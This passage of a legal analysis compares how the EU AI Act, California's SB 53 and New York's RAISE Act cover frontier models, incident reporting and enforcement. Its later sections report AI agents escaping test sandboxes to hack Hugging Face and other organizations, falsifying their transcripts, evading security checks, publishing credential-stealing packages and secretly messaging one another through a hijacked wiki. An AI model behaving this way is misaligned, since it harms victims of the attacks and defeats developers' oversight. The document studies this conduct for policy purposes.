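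| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the voluntary Code (most capable models) | Safeguards must withstand attacks; developer considers the model's reliability | Developer must assess loss of control, including resistance to correction | Developer assesses misalignment as a source of risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No standard for the model | Developer must have an off switch | No requirement |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No standard for the model | No off switch; developer must assess the risk of a model evading control | No requirement |
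| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No standard for the model | Developer must have an off switch and report sabotage of a shutdown | Developer must report pursuit of unintended goals |

Whether a law requires a safe system or just paperwork seems to depend more on how well safety can be measured than on whether the law is a general AI law or a dedicated safety statute. The AI Act, a general law, requires robustness of an X-ray program but leaves the developer of a general-purpose model to assess most of the risks. The X-ray program has a defined use, which makes its performance much easier to measure. The Code and SB 53 belong to different kinds of law, yet both rely on developers to assess whether a model might evade control. None of the texts in the table requires a frontier model to be aligned or not to resist shutdown, and nobody has a reliable test for either property.

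An inspector can check an off switch, yet SB 53 left out the requirement for one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a dedicated bill like SB 53, would bring it back. The opposition to SB 1047 probably had more to do with these changes than the kind of law or how easily a switch can be checked.

EU lawmakers required robustness in Article 15 of the AI Act before they had benchmarks for it. They may have been willing to do so because European product law normally sets a broad requirement and lets engineers fill in the details later. A legislature without that tradition might have been more reluctant to require something it couldn't yet measure.

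These explanations are hard to separate because the dedicated statutes cover only general-purpose frontier models, which are the hardest to measure. A dedicated statute for an AI product with one defined use would help. For example, if a state passed an act on self-driving trucks that set a minimum level of performance in fog, that would be evidence that dedicated statutes also require properties when legislators know how to test for them.

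A reliable test for resistance to shutdown would be even more informative. If both the EU and California then required frontier models to pass it, the main obstacle was probably the lack of a test. If only the EU did, the kind of law, or the politics behind it, would look more important. The technical standards for Article 15 will also provide some evidence. If engineers can't agree on required levels of robustness even for X-ray programs, companies will have to decide what is "appropriate," and Article 15 will work much more like a duty to assess.

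## Which developers, models and uses each kind of law covers

Once Article 15 takes effect, a company of any size that sells an X-ray program in the EU will have to make the program robust. SB 53 doesn't cover the program, because it isn't a frontier model. People who prefer broad coverage worry that a narrow law will miss a dangerous developer, while their opponents worry that a broad law will burden thousands of harmless businesses with paperwork.

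*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the paperwork with HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required impact assessments for AI that affects who gets a job, a loan or certain other services. It covered small choices leading to such a decision as well as the decision itself. A company that advertised a job on social media might therefore have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A sensible judge might have rejected that reading, but a cautious company would probably have written the assessment anyway.

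SB 53 is more likely to err by covering too little. To spare smaller companies, it uses two numerical thresholds, neither of which measures danger directly. Newsom had already warned that a similar threshold in SB 1047 could create a false sense of security.

### The thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the EU's first threshold at 10^23 operations. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, and Freshfields, a law firm, notes that fewer models will be presumed general-purpose under the higher figure.

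The figure is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model below the figure can still qualify if it does many different tasks well.

The second threshold is 10^25, where the presumption of systemic risk begins. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

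A company can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It can't win by pointing to its safeguards. Its best argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced models of the day, a standard that rises as AI improves.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) combines its threshold of 10^26 operations for models with a revenue test for companies. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. CSIS reports that New York's final act and a Massachusetts bill adopted the same criterion.

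### Four companies

Suppose that four companies do business in both California and the EU.

The first is a lender that buys a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Under the EU Act this is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the lender will have a deployer's duties and the program's maker will have a provider's. The rules for general-purpose models don't apply, however much computation the program took, because it can only score loans. SB 53 doesn't apply either. Lending and discrimination laws still apply to the lender in both the EU and California.

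The second is a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the same as the Lyon company's. In the EU, the start-up has all eight duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, despite its small revenue. It could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, since a rival model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations took almost 17 times as many. In California, it has no duties under SB 53, not even to report an incident.

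The third is a laboratory with $300 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It has the same eight duties in the EU. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so only SB 53's lighter duties apply. These include the basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower rules and a ban on misleading people about catastrophic risk.

But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. If the laboratory concealed an incident, the Attorney General would have no fine to seek under the act. (An employee whom it punished for speaking up could still sue.)

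The fourth is a developer with $20 billion in revenue and a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It has every duty that either law places on developers of such models.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender with a scoring tool | High-risk duties, shared with the tool's maker | None |
| Start-up: 3 × 10^25 operations, $80 million | Four basic duties and four for systemic risk, unless it wins an exception | None |
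| Laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | The same eight duties | Lighter tier: basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection |
| Developer: 5 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion | The same eight duties | Heavier tier: the lighter duties plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, reports on internal use and an anonymous channel for staff, with civil penalties |

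The laboratory's place in the table can change with its ownership or revenue, even if its model's capabilities stay the same. If it belonged to a group with $1 billion in revenue, it would immediately be a large developer. If it stayed independent and first earned more than $500 million in 2027, it would become one in January 2028.

Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford lawyers and risk specialists, but a poor measure of risk, because a company with few customers can spend billions of dollars of its investors' money on training.

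### How many models are above each line

Using May 2026 estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more are between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's systemic-risk duties would cover about eighteen of the models that Epoch AI tracks, and California's frontier duties would cover three.

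Both counts are probably too low, because developers of closed models, whose weights are private, mostly haven't disclosed how much computation their 2026 models took. All three models above the higher threshold date from 2025. They don't include Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous for a general release. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos took less computation or is missing because only Anthropic has a good estimate.

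SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how much computing they used to train a model, even in their transparency reports. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, and include an estimate of the amount to two significant figures. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

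Even the developer may be unsure how much computation counts toward a law's threshold. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is text produced by one model to train another. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes the synthetic data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If a court excluded it, the model would fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 and the company would have no duties under that law.

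Ball and Ramakrishnan raise more questions of this kind. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, it's unclear whether the lost work counts. If a future model keeps learning while customers use it, its total might keep growing indefinitely. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to plan their training around the answers.

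### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and it improved further with more time to reason, which uses computation after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in the same subjects and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Dozens of small models, each below that threshold, might also be as dangerous together as one large model.

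Legislators could instead cover any model that tests show to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to run the tests.

In a proposal the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company. The United States already regulates many financial and insurance firms mainly this way, with requirements that can depend on the firm's size. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so it makes sense to supervise the whole bank. Regulators approve each drug separately, because little that happens at a manufacturer's offices can make a pill more dangerous after it has shipped. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks.

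They suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Such a company might have to report regularly on any dangerous new capabilities it has found. This would avoid arguments over whether an updated model is "new" and needs its own report. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a valuable training method.

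SB 53 already regulates partly at the company level. It uses a model test to determine which developers it covers, but a large developer's framework must also describe the company's internal governance and its security for unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this mixed design a sensible intermediate step, although they would prefer to drop the model test.

The two tests would sometimes cover different companies. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research and makes efficient models that each take no more than 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Only the spending test would cover it. A retailer with $30 billion in revenue that spent $300 million on a single model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have all of SB 53's duties but none under the spending test. Failing to cover the laboratory seems a worse mistake than covering the retailer if training compute is becoming a less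 reliable guide to danger.

Spending isn't easy to measure either. A company could split its research among several subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to disregard the split, as they do in banking and labor law. Deciding which costs count as research would be harder when the same chips train new models and serve customers. Revenue is easier to measure because accountants already calculate it.

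### Small developers

A spending threshold of $1 billion would exempt almost every start-up, including any that built something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They put more trust in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

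Legislators have tried to write narrower tests for small models. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS links this clause to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The final act does not include the clause. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would not cover other ways engineers might find to make small models powerful.

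A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing if the developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. It would therefore not cover a model above the $5 million threshold if the developer had spent only $20 million in total.

The EU's power of designation is the best of these tools for a small, dangerous model, because the Commission can use it without waiting for a new law. But a company whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train must only document its tests, and need not test whether the model can help people make bioweapons. The Commission might therefore depend on its scientific panel, or on outsiders who happened to study the model, to notice the danger.

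### Open-weight models

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying and modification, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has the same duties as one that sells access.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the EU's exemption for open-source models if it forbids commercial use, charges for access or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. If our start-up published its model without any of these conditions, it would still have all eight duties, because the exemption never covers models with systemic risk. If it then persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk, only two duties would remain, the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

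These rules work less well after the release. Suppose somebody downloads the start-up's model and trains it for an afternoon to remove its refusals to discuss weapons. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which here means more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 appears to cover only people who have themselves used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations. The modifier would probably have no duties under either, though he could still be guilty of a crime if he helped someone build a weapon.

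Regulating the company wouldn't solve this problem for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix or recall copies that people have downloaded. The best point to regulate is therefore the decision to release the weights. A spending test would put that decision under supervision at the largest companies, and a compute test would do so for the largest models, but a small model from a small company could fall outside both.

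The EU Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid this if its terms clearly exclude Europe. If the Dublin firm that makes the hiring tool obtained such a model abroad, used it in the tool and sold the tool in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have duties it could hardly meet, because it wouldn't know how the developer had trained the model.

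### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use an unreleased model internally to write software, trade on financial markets or help design the model's successor. SB 53's duties on internal use apply only to large developers.

That leaves a large gap in the lighter tier, because the basic transparency report is due only when a company makes its model available to others. Our laboratory could use its model internally for a year without telling the state anything, unless a critical safety incident occurred.

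The EU Act excludes research models that aren't yet on the market, but the European Commission considers a model to be on the market, even before its release, if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that decided which customers' accounts to close would probably count as on the market, but one that only traded with the company's own money probably wouldn't.

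If the company puts the model on the market, the Commission considers the risk duties to apply from the main training run onward. But its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

The clearest advantage of regulating the company is that it covers internal use, because a spending test applies whether or not the company releases anything. Regulating the company would also let officials consider several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it. Each might look acceptable when assessed separately, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

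The spending test would cover our laboratory only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Coverage under the EU Act would depend largely on whether helping to design the next model counts as "essential" to a product that customers don't yet have.

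## Whether the laws catch catastrophic risk and loss of control

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each have separate definitions for the risks that covered developers must assess in advance and the incidents they must report afterward. A model's escape from human control fits the risk definitions easily but fits the incident definitions badly, as several escapes in 2026 showed.

### The risks a developer must plan for

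*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. *Recital 110* gives examples ranging from major accidents to threats to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Effects can count if they are reasonably foreseeable, so developers can't wait for harm to occur before acting.

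The Code of Practice makes catastrophic risk easier to cover by singling out four risks, including weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It sets no minimum number of victims for any of them.

SB 53 is more exact. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

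- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Every part of this definition leaves something out. If a model committed 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, it would take $2 billion without any single theft coming near the threshold. A court might treat the thefts as one incident, but the act doesn't settle that. If criminals closely directed a model while it shut down a power grid, the attack might not count because the model had human oversight. The Code's hacking risk has no such condition. California's list also omits manipulation. The act excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and, according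 to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares.

These gaps matter less for planning than they might seem, because a company that seriously studies whether its model could help someone kill 60 people will also learn whether it could help kill 40. The legislature also broadened the definition somewhat as the bill progressed. In July 2025 the threshold was still more than 100 deaths, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly.

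### The events a developer must report

Reporting duties depend on different definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, sets out the European one. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
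- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents," which also come in four categories:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
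- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

If a terrorist group used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 30 people and seriously injured ten, the developer would have to report it in the EU, where one death is enough. In California the developer would not have to report it, because the 40 victims fall short of the threshold of more than 50, and the developer hasn't lost control of the model, which gave a user the help he asked for. The developer would have to report only if at least 11 more people were seriously hurt or the damage passed $1 billion.

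The two laws also seem to define "property" differently. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, so the destruction of a company's data could count toward the $1 billion threshold. LawAI thinks the EU definition refers to physical objects, at least for AI systems. An attack that destroyed $300 million worth of data might therefore fall outside both laws, because the loss is below California's threshold and data may not count as property under the EU definition.

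### How quickly a report is due

The EU Act requires reports "without undue delay." The Code replaces this with fixed deadlines that depend on the harm, while the American acts mostly use one deadline regardless of the harm.

| Law | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
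| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |

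Samwald and colleagues give a company longer to report a death than a cyberattack. One likely reason is that an attack can still be spreading, while tracing a death to a model may take days.

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and can start running earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company couldn't delay its report by keeping an internal investigation open. But the deadline applies only to a *critical safety incident*, and New York copied California's definition of that term, so its law doesn't cover any new kinds of event.

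The European reports are also much more detailed. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Signatories of the Code must describe the chain of events, the harm and its root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

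### A definition written for other products

LawAI's main criticism is that the whole European duty depends on the term "serious incident," which the Act defines only for AI systems. Lawmakers didn't adapt that definition when they added the chapter on general-purpose models.

A model hacking into a company is one example of the mismatch. Usually nobody dies, and most companies aren't critical infrastructure. If "property" means only physical objects, stolen passwords and altered files don't count as property damage either. On this reading, a developer could lose control of its most capable model, know that it had attacked another company's computers, and have no duty to report it.

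The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code uses similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to warn regulators about growing dangers, and EU courts consider a provision's purpose as well as its words. But neither document binds a court, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission had added an outcome that isn't in the Act.

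Even the Commission's reading may not cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of an AI incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* argues that EU lawmakers seem to have defined a serious incident as a risk that has already materialized. If a firewall stopped a model from copying itself to an outside computer, the developer would have no clear duty to report the attempt. The Code asks developers to include any related pattern of near misses in a serious incident report, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, so the developer would mention such attempts only if a serious incident followed.

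Near misses are hard to define. A popular chatbot may refuse thousands of dangerous requests a day, and each could have led to harm if the refusal had failed. LawAI would cover a near miss if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. That would exclude routine refusals, but it's close to wording in SB 53 that LawAI itself criticizes. LawAI's objection is that a developer can't confidently judge whether an event shows "materially increased" risk. A test based on an observable event, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, would be easier to apply.

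### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best test of these definitions, because so much about it is now public. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack.

OpenAI probably didn't have to report this under the text of the EU Act alone, but it probably did under the Commission's interpretation, because a model had carried out a cyberattack after circumventing the controls meant to isolate it.

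It's still uncertain whether the Act covered the models. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it didn't intend to release. MLex (2026) reports that the Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't extend to real-world testing, but that it's unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test. LawAI points out that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, before the agents reached Hugging Face. LawAI argues that if Sol brings the incident within the Act, OpenAI must report the relevant information about it, including the internal model's role. The argument is convincing for this case, but it depends on Sol happening to be involved. If OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

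Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary, so they don't show that either company thought it had a legal duty. The Commission's AI Office has since sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's (2026) *AI must remain under human direction*.

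In California the case for a duty is weaker. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through SB 53's definition element by element. With no injuries and limited financial damage, only the category on deception was left. They found each part of it uncertain:

- *Deception.* The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. In July the public evidence didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
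- *Outside a test designed to elicit it.* OpenAI was running a test, but it had designed the test to measure hacking, and not to see whether models would deceive their developer.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest part to satisfy, because the actual damage was so far from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Later evidence has strengthened the case on deception. LawAI notes that some agents falsified their own transcripts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The question of catastrophic risk is no easier than before. The reporting duty may not apply at all, because SB 53 requires reports only about models above its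 compute threshold, and the public doesn't know whether the internal model passed it.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states more definitely that the law doesn't require OpenAI to report the hack and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't say whether these included California's Office of Emergency Services. Reports to that office are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

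### Australia and Anthropic

Much less is public about the June breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. LawAI cites it as another OpenAI incident that the company may not have reported. The breach doesn't fit the Act's definition well, because an Australian portal is unlikely to be critical infrastructure in the EU's sense, and a breach of patients' privacy would count only if it infringed obligations under EU law. Unless the breach led to injury or physical damage, the duty to report would again depend on the Commission's wording about cybersecurity, and on whether the model was on the European market. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office. Under SB 53, the breach would be reportable only if it injured someone or met all the conditions on deception.

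On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Much as in the Hugging Face case, the break-ins would be reportable in the EU on the Commission's reading if the Act covered at least one of the models.

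In California, Anthropic has a stronger argument than OpenAI that it did not have to file a report. OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic had left the connection open by mistake, so its models may not have needed to deceive anyone or subvert any controls. In both cases an AI model broke into the victims' computers, but SB 53 distinguishes the cases by how the model behaved toward its developer.

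| Event | Reportable under the EU Act? | Reportable under SB 53? | Did the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal, June | Unclear | Apparently not, unless someone was injured or the model deceived OpenAI | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Hugging Face, July | Probably, on the Commission's reading | Arguably not | Yes in the EU; unknown in California |
| Anthropic's breaches, disclosed July 30 | Probably, on the Commission's reading, if the Act covered one of the models | Probably not | Anthropic informed the Commission; unknown in California |

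The New York and Illinois acts didn't apply to any of these events, because neither takes effect until 2027. They define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they would have left the same doubts.

### Escapes with no obvious victim

Two other OpenAI incidents caused even less harm. In May, OpenAI agents flooded the public software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office.

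Also in the spring, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI called this misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company did file a report on it, although the Commission wouldn't say when. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it isn't clear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any did. OpenAI reported this incident but not one in which its agents had tried to steal credentials. The definition of a serious incident gave it little guidance on either decision.

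Reporting such events could be useful. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the law had required a report of each breakout, officials might have asked questions before the models reached Hugging Face. But they might not have received any reports, because a company can't report breakouts it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, for example.

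California's quarterly summaries of internal risk could describe an escape that injured nobody. But LawAI points out that a developer has to summarize only the assessments it chooses to conduct, so it can limit what the state learns by investigating less.

### Breadth and high thresholds

Critics of general AI laws say that catastrophic risk gets lost among lesser concerns. Recital 110 gives them some support, because it lists discriminatory content alongside major accidents. But the Code singles out four grave risks, and the doubts about Hugging Face arose because lawmakers used one definition of a serious incident for both hiring software and frontier models, not because the Act is broad. Supporters of general laws like shared definitions, but sharing this one was a mistake. The EU could write a separate definition for models and keep the rest of the Act.

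Critics of dedicated statutes say their thresholds are so high that warning events fall below them. This is largely true of SB 53's reporting duty. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion makes sense for deciding what a company should plan for, since it keeps the law focused on disasters rather than everyday software faults. It works badly as a test of what to report, because smaller events can warn of a disaster. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that a developer often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it, and investigation is one purpose of a report.

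The AI Office learned of at least three of the incidents described here. This is only weak evidence that the European law works better, because both companies were also willing to talk. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, calls that willingness a weak foundation for a security regime. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may not have disclosed them.

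Another dedicated statute could also set a lower bar for reporting than California chose. California's enacted text requires a death or bodily injury before a loss of control must be reported, although a press release on the State Senate website listed "loss of model control" as a reportable incident without mentioning injury. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report of a sabotaged shutdown even if nobody was hurt. Its exclusion for structured testing might let a developer argue that an escape from a test was still part of the test, but a clause limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would prevent that.

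## Who enforces the requirements, and with what results so far

The European Commission couldn't yet fine OpenAI or order it to change anything when the company told it about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on August 2. California's attorney general could already enforce SB 53, but that law doesn't include a power to halt a model.

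### The AI Office's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and *Article 88, EU AI Act* requires it to assign this work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a model is dangerous can only ask the Commission to act.

The office's powers escalate, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains. If the office suspected that the Lyon company hadn't tested its model properly, it would start by demanding documents, such as test results. If those weren't enough, or if the Scientific Panel of outside experts sent a formal alert about a systemic risk, the office could evaluate the model itself or appoint panel members to do it. The company would have to give the evaluators access to the model, and to its source code if they asked. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on July 20, according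 to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026).

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the office can then require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office may hold talks with the company first. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case, as it often does in competition law.

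The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market is less useful when the company hasn't released the model, because withdrawal wouldn't shut down a copy in the developer's own data center in Texas. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw. If the Act covered the model at all, the Commission would have had to demand better safeguards instead.

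### How large the fines are

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* confirms that the 2026 amendments kept the 3 percent figure. The 7 percent maximum that some news reports mention applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The Indian Express, for example, gives it as the top of the range for the whole Act.

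ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same 3 percent ceiling for a company that withholds information, ignores a required measure or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withholding information or access. He may have meant a separate penalty for makers of AI systems who mislead the authorities, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts at 1 percent. If the fine for hiding evidence of poor safety were much smaller than the fine for poor safety itself, a company facing the larger fine would gain by hiding the evidence.

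For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest possible EU fine would be about $600 million. The largest under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of the developer's revenue. For the start-up with $80 million in revenue, 3 percent would be only $2.4 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead, which is about a fifth of its annual revenue. According to Mondaq, the actual amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

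| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can officials demand to test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials stop a model? | They can have it taken off the EU market | No | No |
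| Largest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

### Attorneys general and auditors

California and New York rely on their attorneys general to enforce the requirements. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians from the campaign group PauseAI UK, points out that neither state can halt a released model that is causing harm, and that no public body both tests models before release and has the power to block them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask a court to block such releases, but the law no longer includes either provision.

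An attorney general also has to find out that a company has broken the law. If our San Francisco company promised to test whether its model could help someone make bioweapons and then skipped the tests, its published framework would look the same. The attorney general might learn of it from an employee, so SB 53's whistleblower protections matter more than they first appear to. New York's final act has no such protections, but it creates an office to oversee frontier developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Because the department already inspects banks, it may be better at reading risk reports than an attorney general's office, which mostly litigates.

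Private lawsuits might add some pressure. The PauseAI UK briefing notes that the American laws create no new right to sue, but that the risk assessments and incident reports they require could become evidence in an ordinary negligence case. If thieves used a model to rob a bank, the bank could show that the developer had identified the danger months earlier and done nothing. Damages could far exceed SB 53's penalties. The prospect of being sued could also encourage developers to write less down.

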